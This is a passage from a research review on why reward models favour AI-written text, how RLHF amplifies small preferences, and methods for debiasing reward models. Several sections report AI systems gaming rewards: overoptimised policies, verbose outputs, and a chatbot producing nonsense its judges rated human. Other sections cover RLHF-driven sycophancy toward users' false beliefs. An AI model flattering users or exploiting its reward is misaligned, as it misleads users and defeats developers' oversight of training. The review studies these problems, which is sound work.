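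To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two shrank early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With data from another collection, the difference shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

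Two GRM models kept a large gap between human and AI text after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their extra training term preserves the original language model's ability to generate text. In the detection benchmark, the Gemma-based GRM model favoured AI news articles, while the Llama-based one favoured human ones. The base language model may therefore affect the gap, although these two models also differ in size.

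Malik and colleagues tested inheritance on whole responses. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and compared how reward models built from different language models ranked them. Every reward model ranked the same responses, so differences in quality could not explain differences in ranking. Reward models slightly favoured responses by the language model they came from, or by its close relatives. This held for reward models trained on the same data. The data mattered too, since training on the Tulu mixture, which includes responses by a Tulu model, raised the rank of Tulu responses.

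Fein and colleagues, by contrast, used a likelihood-based measure and found no consistent preference of this kind. The effect is probably small, and it concerns which AI model's text scores highest.

The model that a reward model was built from had a larger effect during RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Most decent reward models from the Tulu lineage raised this to about 60. Reward models built from Llama Instruct helped much less, even though they did better on RewardBench 2 and Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same base model. This suggests that a model's training as an assistant still matters after it becomes a reward model.

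These comparisons would miss any preference for AI text that all the language models share. A better test would compare reward models built from a base model with ones built from its aligned version. Malik and colleagues trained such pairs. Using the aligned version of Llama 8B raised the average score on RewardBench 2 from 64.9 to 72.8, but they did not measure the gap between the reward models' scores for human and AI writing.

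### How optimisation turns a mild preference into a habit

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in two ways, A and B, which are equally likely before RLHF, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The ideal score difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$. Putting it into the closed-form solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{\ln(0.6/0.4)/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

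With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, so the trained policy gives A 98% of the time.

| β | How often the ideal policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | More than 99.9% |

Malik and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their RLHF runs, so values this low are realistic, though training may stop well short of the ideal policy.

Small preferences can add up to a large score gap. For example, there might be ten independent choices of style, each with 60% of people preferring the same option. Suppose human writers pick the majority's option half the time, while the trained model picks it 98% of the time. The model's text would then score about 2 points higher on average, and the scores would separate AI text from human text with an AUROC above 99%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of people would choose the AI text when the gap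 is 2 points.

That prediction assumes people's preferences add up as the scores do. Readers who slightly like each feature on its own may find all ten together tiresome. This could help explain how a reward model can separate AI and human stories almost perfectly when general readers are much more evenly divided.

The example also assumes that the same reward model trains the policy and scores the text, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 with its own reward models. Optimisation can explain why GPT-4's stories scored so highly under OpenAssistant's reward model only if OpenAI's reward models learned similar preferences.

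### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the classic pattern of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the large model's scores eventually began to fall.

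*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) found a similar split with human readers in a comparison of several small policies trained with different rewards. LLM judges gave their highest scores to the policy trained against a GRM reward model, but human annotators consistently ranked it low, often because its responses were verbose or incomplete. The judges and annotators otherwise mostly agreed, so the judges seem to have shared this reward model's weakness.

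Training can also raise automatic scores without making a difference that people notice. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used generative reward models to train models for writing tasks, and marked some of its automatic scores as possibly inflated. When people compared one trained model with the imitation-trained model it started from on 166 tasks, the trained model won 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times (64%).

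The choice of reward model affects how much a policy relies on style. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared policies trained with the same data and settings but different reward models. Reward models that were better at putting substance before style produced policies with less stylistic bias. This is a correlation, and the reward models may differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that policies learn some of their style from the reward.

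### The amplification argument

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for how RLHF changes the frequency of any property of a response. They apply it to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model's response has the property. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with the property, and $m_0$ the average over those without it. The ideal policy changes the frequency by

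$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

In the example with answers A and B, $p = 0.5$, $m_1 = 57.7$ and $m_0 = 1$. The change is 0.48, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 98%. If the starting model almost always or almost never shows the property, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so the change is usually small.

When the KL penalty is strong, the change in how often a policy uses a style depends mainly on which style has the higher average reward, but when the penalty is weak, a few responses with very high scores can dominate. Suppose half of a model's responses are plain and all score 1. The other half are ornate, and 90% of those score 0 while 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 5$), training reduces ornate responses from 50% to 47%. With a weak one ($\beta = 0.5$), it raises them to 85%, nearly all of them the rare kind that scores 3. A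 reward model can thus train a policy to use a style more often even if it gives that style a lower average score.

Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward to annotators' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than the alternatives if the average log-odds of annotators choosing them are positive. A majority for the agreeing response on most pairs doesn't guarantee this. If 60% of annotators choose the agreeing response in nine pairs, but only 1% choose it in a tenth, the average log-odds are $(9 \times 0.41 - 4.6)/10 \approx -0.1$, so agreeing responses get a slightly lower average reward.

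The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

A language model generated several responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward score was kept. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore push the same behaviour in opposite directions, depending on the reward.

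Shapira and colleagues tested agreement rather than assistant-like style, but the formula applies to both. It also shows that optimisation can only amplify differences already present in the reward, so it cannot explain their origin. They could come from a feature that happened to accompany better answers, or from a preference inherited from the language model on which the reward model was built, rather than from a taste for AI writing.

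### Two habits that OpenAI traced to rewards

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stylistic habit that spread from a single reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks, some containing the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Training applied this reward only when the personality was switched on, yet mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some responses containing the words later became examples for other models to imitate. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy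 personality, used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

This is the clearest case of a reward creating an unintended habit. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, but it also encouraged creature metaphors. The case also shows that reinforcement and imitation can strengthen each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

In an earlier case, optimisation probably amplified a real user preference instead of an accidental one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tested the model before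 its release seemed to like it.

### Style learned by imitation

Models pick up some habits from the example responses they learn to imitate. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models by asking only for "a story". More than half had a lighthouse, over a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 common words.

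One of the models was OLMo 3, whose training data are public. The researchers searched its data for stories containing any of the 11 words. For preference pairs, they counted only the chosen response.

| Training stage | Stories in the data | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

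"Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in published novels, 52.7 times in the stories OLMo 3 saw after its initial training, and 2,428 times in the stories by the four models. The training stories could have introduced the name, but copying its frequency would not make it this common. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment might favour stories without copyrighted characters or adult content, both of which are common in the training stories.

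The higher shares in the later stages might mean that preference training rewarded these words, but we can't tell without the rejected responses. If the words were just as common in the rejected responses, training on the pairs would not favour them. Many of the training stories are fan fiction or other specific kinds of story, so the words may be more common among the examples closest to a plain request for a story. A direct test would be to remove these stories from the data and retrain the model.

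*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that imitation can narrow what a model writes about. The models' writing became less varied as the number of examples grew and as the models fitted the examples more closely. The researchers then labelled each document with its topic and other features of its content. During imitation training, the model saw these labels but did not learn to predict them, so it learned how to write a response without learning the examples' narrow choice of content. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary imitation training and the base model.

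Other research suggests that imitation plays a smaller role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work in which imitation preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. The results probably depend on the examples, as experiments by Karouzos and colleagues and by Skobelev and colleagues suggest.

Some features of a model's style don't reveal whether it learned them from example responses or from rewards. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that em dash use varied greatly between developers, with none in Llama's text and many more in DeepSeek V3's than in Claude Opus 4.6's. It attributes the differences to post-training, which includes both example responses and rewards.

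Imitation can explain why aligned models write alike, but their shared style raises a reward model's score only if the reward model favours it. Imitation and the reward model's preference may be linked, because the training examples often come from models that have already been through RLHF. OpenAI, for example, says it uses "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". A model trained only by imitation can therefore pick up habits that optimisation created in another model.

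### What each cause predicts

Each cause should produce a score gap under different conditions. In the table, an advantage means a higher score than human writing on the same prompt.

| Cause | Base model's text | Text by a model trained only by imitation | Text by a preference-trained model | Reward model trained on pairs that include human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from AI-only pairs | Little advantage, as it resembles human writing | Advantage or disadvantage, depending on the pairs | The same | Gap moves towards the annotators' actual preference |
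| AI labelling | Little advantage | Advantage | Advantage | Gap persists with AI judges and may shrink with human ones |
| Inheritance | Advantage mainly for relatives of the reward model | The same | The same | Gap narrows if there are enough pairs |
| Optimisation | No advantage | Little, unless the examples came from an optimised model | Clear advantage that grows with training | Advantage remains for policies trained against this reward model |
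| Imitation | No advantage | Most of the advantage | Little more | Depends on whether annotators like the imitated style |

Researchers have compared text from base and aligned models using only the implicit reward, which is defined in a way that almost guarantees higher scores for aligned text. Liu and colleagues found that chat models' text scored much higher than base models' text, a result consistent with all five causes.

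Lee and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of imitation alone. Their detector separated human writing from text by an OLMo model trained only by imitation about as well as from text by three Phi-3 models, which had also been through direct preference optimisation. But they had trained the detector to recognise AI text, so this is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

Lee and colleagues trained a simpler version of the same detector only on the pairs of human and ChatGPT answers. This alone raised the average AUROC on GPT-4's text from 79.0% to 90.5%. A few thousand examples can therefore easily change the score of human writing, as one would expect if ordinary preference data constrain it only weakly. But the labels depended only on who wrote each answer, so the experiment doesn't show how readers' choices would change the gap.

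Xu and Zubiaga used preference pairs with no AI text for one of their two tasks. They trained Llama 7B on Stack Exchange answers, with a reward model that had learned from users' votes on those answers. In both this task and the other, which used AlpacaFarm, RLHF tended to make text longer, more repetitive and easier to identify as AI-written. This suggests that optimisation can produce a recognisable AI style even when people wrote and judged all the responses in the preference data. They did not measure whether an independent reward model scored the trained model's text above human answers.

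Researchers have tested inheritance by comparing AI models' responses and single words, and they have tested how optimisation affects sycophancy and particular words. They have not tested how either contributes to the gap in scores between human and AI text.

A single experiment could test most of these predictions. Researchers could collect responses from each published training stage of an OLMo model and human responses to the same prompts, then score them all with several ordinary reward models. If the gap were as wide after imitation training as after preference training, optimising OLMo could not be the main cause, though the examples it imitated might still reflect another model's optimisation. Retraining the reward models on readers' comparisons of human and AI responses would then show how much of the gap came from the lack of human writing in the original data.

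## Can reward models be corrected?

Researchers can weaken a reward model's preference for known surface features, such as length or confident wording. They have tested these corrections mainly on AI responses, so the effect on the gap between human and AI writing is unknown. A correction can also push a language model towards a different bias. Reward models trained on professional writers' edits rank acclaimed human prose above AI prose, but some of that success may come from recognising who wrote a text.

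### Editing a finished reward model

An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal vector $h$ and a list of weights $w$:

$$r = w^{\top}h + b.$$

Fein and colleagues corrected biases by removing a direction from $h$. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only the weights $w$.

The researchers begin with about 54,000 pairs from the Skywork preference data. They train a small additional network to split the difference between two responses' vectors into separate quantities, including one reserved for each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and agreement with the user. They tie each quantity to its feature using measured differences, such as differences in word count. For most features, they also use rewrites that add or remove the feature.

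Next, they find the direction $C$ in which the vectors vary with a feature, and subtract some of the weights' component along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the whole component, which has the same effect on the scores as deleting that direction from $h$. Smaller values remove only part of it. In the earlier example, where a long wrong answer scored 2.5 and a short right one scored 2, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ along the length direction would halve the weight on length. The long answer's score would drop to 1.25, so the right answer would score higher. For each feature, BiasReducer uses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount.

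Finally, BiasReducer chooses which corrections to apply to a new set of responses. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores, then combines up to four corrections. This step does not require knowing which responses people prefer.

The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The comparison method, RRM, trains the reward model further on additional pairs designed to reduce bias.

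| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, cases where the better response has the plainer style | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena pairs where people rejected the longer response | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven kinds of superficial bias | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain came on 1,000 Arena pairs in which the rejected response was at least 30% longer than the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. The original reward models picked the rejected response about two-thirds of the time, and the corrected ones did so about half the time, as guessing would. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100% on this test, so the gain shows that the correction weakened the preference for length and formatting, but not that it improved the models' judgement of content.

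Correcting the reward model also affected the language models trained with it. Training with an uncorrected reward model built on Mistral 7B lengthened Qwen3 4B's average response from 274 to 331 words. Training with the corrected version lengthened it only to 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the correction shortened responses from 318 to 291 words without changing their rated quality. The correction also made both language models agree with users less. The quality ratings came from an LLM judge, which may share the reward model's bias toward AI style.

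Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct individual neurons instead of the final weights. Using 500 examples, they measure how each neuron's activity correlates with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. They fix the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values whenever the reward model scores a response, so their activity no longer varies between responses. The method changed fewer than 2% of the neurons in either reward model tested.

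The effect on the reward models themselves was tiny. On RewardBench pairs where the better response was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting 0.001 points per character raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the better response was longer.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label preference data for training two language models. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses with its own, the intervention usually helped. For Llama 3 8B with FsfairX, the intervention raised the win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. But on the version of the test that adjusts for length, the penalty did better, with 44.0% to the intervention's 39.5%. The intervention also barely changed the average length of responses, so it did little to correct the best-known bias, which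 is towards length.

The researchers chose the neurons by correlation, so "causal" refers only to the act of fixing them. A neuron that tracks length may also carry information about quality, and other neurons may carry the same information about length.

Neither paper measures how its correction changes scores for human writing compared with AI writing. This would be easy to check, because one of the reward models that BiasReducer corrected is a GRM of the same size and family as the one that scored human reviews above AI reviews 73% of the time.

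### Accounting for annotators' bias during training

A reward model may be biased because its annotators were. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) estimate the annotators' bias while training on their choices. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), so it corrects the implicit reward of the language model being trained. They note that the same correction would work for a separate reward model.

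The developer first declares a feature that should not count. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not, and let $\theta_k$ be annotator $k$'s bias towards it. The chance that this annotator chooses $y_1$ is then

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big).$$

Training fits the reward and the biases together. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators choose the one with the feature 73% of the time. Ordinary training gives that response one extra point of reward. If $\theta_k$ is 1, the bias term already predicts the 73%, so the two responses can get equal reward. Each choice in favour of the feature then updates the language model with a weight of 0.27, and each choice against it with a weight of 0.73. Because 73% of choices are in favour and 27% are against, their effects cancel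 on average.

However, the choices alone cannot determine how much of a shared preference is bias. Adding $c$ to the reward of every response with the feature, and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias, leaves all the predictions unchanged:

$$r(x,y) + c\,\delta(y) + (\theta_k - c)\,\delta(y) = r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(y).$$

Preference data can show that one annotator likes long responses more than another does, but not whether long responses are better or everyone has the same bias. By default, BA-DPO treats the shared preference as bias and keeps long responses about as common as they were in the starting model. Developers can instead set a target frequency, but they have to decide what it should be.

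In the first test, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with known biases. Each response ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. In a model with half a billion parameters, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO raised it to about 55%. Across gender and race in two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

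The second test used real choices by 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset, with length as the declared feature. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average response from 289 to 385 tokens, while BA-DPO lengthened it to between 335 and 341, about half as much. Removing the whole increase would not necessarily be better, because some longer responses are better. A more useful measure is how much better the implicit reward predicts choices when the responses differ in length than when they don't. With BA-DPO, this advantage fell from 12.6 percentage points to 2 or less in the smaller model, but only from 9.5 to between 3 and 5 in a larger one.

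The experiment did not test human writing, because all the responses in MultiPref came from language models. If preference data included human writing, a developer could declare AI authorship as the feature. BA-DPO would then discount the annotators' shared preference for AI text, even if they had good reasons for it. Deciding whether to do this would require a judgement about quality that can't be drawn from the annotators' choices.

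### When a correction strengthens another bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that after a feature is removed from the reward, training may raise the score through another feature that the reward model favours.

Removing one bias from a reward model can expose another. Suppose a reward model adds up points for correctness, length and confidence. A detailed right answer earns 2, 2 and 0 points, for a total of 4. A short, confident wrong answer earns 0, 0 and 3, for a total of 3. If developers remove the points for length, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one still scores 3. A policy trained on the corrected reward will learn to give the wrong answer, because the length bias no longer offsets the confidence bias.

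A standard test may miss this because it uses a fixed set of responses. If confident wrong answers are rare in that set, the correction looks successful. Training then makes them common. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set can reliably detect the problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. They construct four cases that look identical on the fixed set but have different outcomes after training:

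- the correction improves the responses without affecting other biases;
- it improves the responses but changes another bias;
- it changes another bias and the responses get no better, or get worse;
- it leaves other biases alone but makes the responses worse, because it removed useful information.

The four cases differ only in the starting language model. To tell them apart, developers also need to measure the responses of policies trained with the original and corrected rewards, including features that the correction did not target. These measurements can still miss differences in other features.

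In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for each token. They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence (right answers against wrong ones) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
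| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker, because stated confidence rose only slightly and shorter responses could be less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving out steps that help the model find an answer.

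Lamparth and colleagues also retested an existing method that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the adjustment, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Fein and colleagues had found similar overcorrection in reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias.

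The researchers then reviewed 30 published corrections. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others improved the trained policy, but their papers did not include enough data on other biases to rule out substitution. The papers on the other 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy.

BA-DPO's experiments provide independent evidence of substitution. Ferrara and colleagues tested an older method that penalises length during DPO. At its published strength, it cut responses to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO and 58% in the starting model. BA-DPO has a similar weakness because it corrects only the features that developers declare. BiasReducer corrects several features at once, and its main results cover the length and sycophancy of trained policies, but not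 their stated confidence or factual accuracy.

Substitution would be harder to prevent for AI style than for length, because no short list of features covers a whole style. A policy no longer rewarded for lists and bold text could use more stock phrases or a more predictable sentence rhythm instead.

### Learning from professional writers' edits

Another approach is to train on different people's judgements. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the LAMP dataset, in which professional writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs to remove clichés, needless explanation and other faults. Each edited paragraph counts as better than the original, and both have a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained their Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on 1,000 of these pairs. The best version learned both to pick the better paragraph and to predict the scores.

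They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. They also tested Pangram, a commercial AI detector, by counting the text it scored as less likely to be AI-written in each comparison as the better one.

| Comparison | WQRM | AI detector | Skywork reward model | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning author and AI | 99.8% | 100% | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people or AI | 80.6% | 72.6% | 68.1% | 56.2% |
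| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Award-winning author and student imitator | 67.3% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| AI responses judged by Arena users | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 60.5% | 40.9% |

The detector averaged 65.0% without any training in writing quality, because the human text was usually better in these tests. WQRM's near-perfect result against AI text could therefore come from recognising authorship. Its results on edited paragraphs and student imitations are better evidence that it learned something about quality, because the detector did little or no better than chance on those tests. The student comparison is especially useful because people wrote both texts.

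WQRM was no better than chance at predicting the choices of Arena users. Those users may have judged helpfulness more than prose, but the result also fits the evidence that trained writers and general readers have different tastes. Training a reward model on professionals' edits replaces general readers' preferences with those of professionals.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. Versions of the same models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and WQRM picked the one it scored highest. For each draft, three of the writers ranked WQRM's pick, a randomly chosen revision and the original. The average ranks were 1.58 for WQRM's pick, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original.

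The writers agreed with WQRM's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. AI had written every version, so WQRM could not have succeeded just by telling human writing from AI writing, though it may have favoured the least AI-like revision. The test used WQRM only to select among finished texts, whereas a language model trained against it would have more opportunity to exploit its errors.

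WQRM's training on short paragraphs may limit its use. In Xia and colleagues' test, in which a reward model must pick the best of four stories, WQRM was right 24.0% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also retrained WQRM with 100 added paragraphs by award-winning authors, each given a score of 10, and 80 by writing students, each given 7.5. The retrained model gave writing by a wider group of award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. This gap is weak evidence about quality because the added scores depended only on who wrote each paragraph.

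### Learning to follow detailed writing requests

In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs without asking anyone which text is better. They start with a writing request that has several requirements, such as a length, a tone and a point to include. They treat a response to the full request as chosen and a response to a version with some requirements removed as rejected. They then train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

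For the test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each of 550 requests, with zero to four requirements removed. The reward model had to rank the responses by how many requirements remained. It got the whole order right for 78.0% of requests, compared with 45.3% for the better of two Skywork models and 79.4% for human annotators. Training Qwen2.5 7B with the reward model raised Qwen's score on WritingBench, an automatic writing test, from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100. The same training with a Skywork reward model raised it to 61.2.

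This reward has a clearer target than general preference, since failing to meet a requirement is a real fault. But it gives little guidance on style when two responses meet all the requirements. The test included only AI responses, so it doesn't show how the reward model would score human writing.

### Human writing as the preferred response

The most direct way to reverse a preference for AI text would be to pair human and AI responses and always label the human one as chosen. But the reward model might then learn only to recognise human authorship. Lee and colleagues built their AI detector in almost the same way, but labelled the AI response as chosen.

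The Bradley–Terry loss shows why this happens. Suppose the reward model adds $c$ points to human writing, and the human response is better by $q$ points. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma(c + q).$$

Since the human response always wins, increasing $c$ lowers the loss regardless of the quality of the two texts. The size of each training update depends on $1 - \sigma(c+q)$. For two equally good texts, this value is 0.5 when $c$ is 0 but only 0.01 when $c$ is 4.6. Once the reward model can recognise human authorship, it learns almost nothing more about quality. A policy trained against it would gain more from imitating surface signs of human writing, perhaps including mistakes, than from writing better.

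Xia and colleagues ran into this problem when they built StoryReward. Training on direct comparisons between human and AI stories converged quickly and worked poorly, which they attribute to the large differences in quality and surface style. They used other kinds of pairs instead:

- About 6,000 pairs compare two human stories of a similar kind, and the one with more readers counts as better.
- About 30,000 compare a human story with an AI rewrite that introduces a specific flaw, such as a weaker ending.
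- About 10,000 compare two AI continuations of a human story, and the better one is by a model that could see the real continuation.

The remaining pairs, roughly half of the 100,000, contain AI stories labelled by another AI. A reward model cannot use authorship to tell two texts apart when humans wrote both or AI wrote both. It can do so in the rewritten pairs, though limiting each rewrite to one flaw leaves fewer clues about who wrote it. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the continuations on only 20 examples each.

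The better version of StoryReward picked the best of four stories 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing model tested. It also did better than other reward models when the best story was written by a human. Annotators then ranked 16 AI stories for each of about 100 prompts. They ranked StoryReward's top choice below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. Since the same language model wrote every story, this is good evidence that StoryReward learned more than how to recognise who wrote a story. But the researchers did not use it to train a language model, so the test doesn't show whether readers would like the stories such a model would write.

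Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot by rewarding it whenever a judge model classified its reply as human. When they used existing language models as judges, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies that the judges classified as human. They then trained their own judge on human and AI replies. A version that saw only the reply, without the conversation, relied too much on style and rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. They then showed the judge the conversation and trained it on some mismatched conversations to try to make it check whether a reply made sense. The final system also had a separate reward for empathy. They report large improvements, but their evaluation relies heavily on an AI judge and simulated users, so it is weak evidence of what people would like.

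Training with a different reward model can produce writing that people prefer. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, annotators disliked the verbose policy trained with a GRM reward model, but preferred the one trained with the PrefBERT reward model to all the other trained policies. The experiment did not isolate the effect of choosing human writing over AI writing.

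The best evidence that readers like text from models trained towards human writing comes from the copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on individual authors' books. Both general readers and trained writers preferred the copies' excerpts to human imitations. That training had no reward model to exploit, and each copy learned one author's voice instead of a general idea of what human writing looks like.
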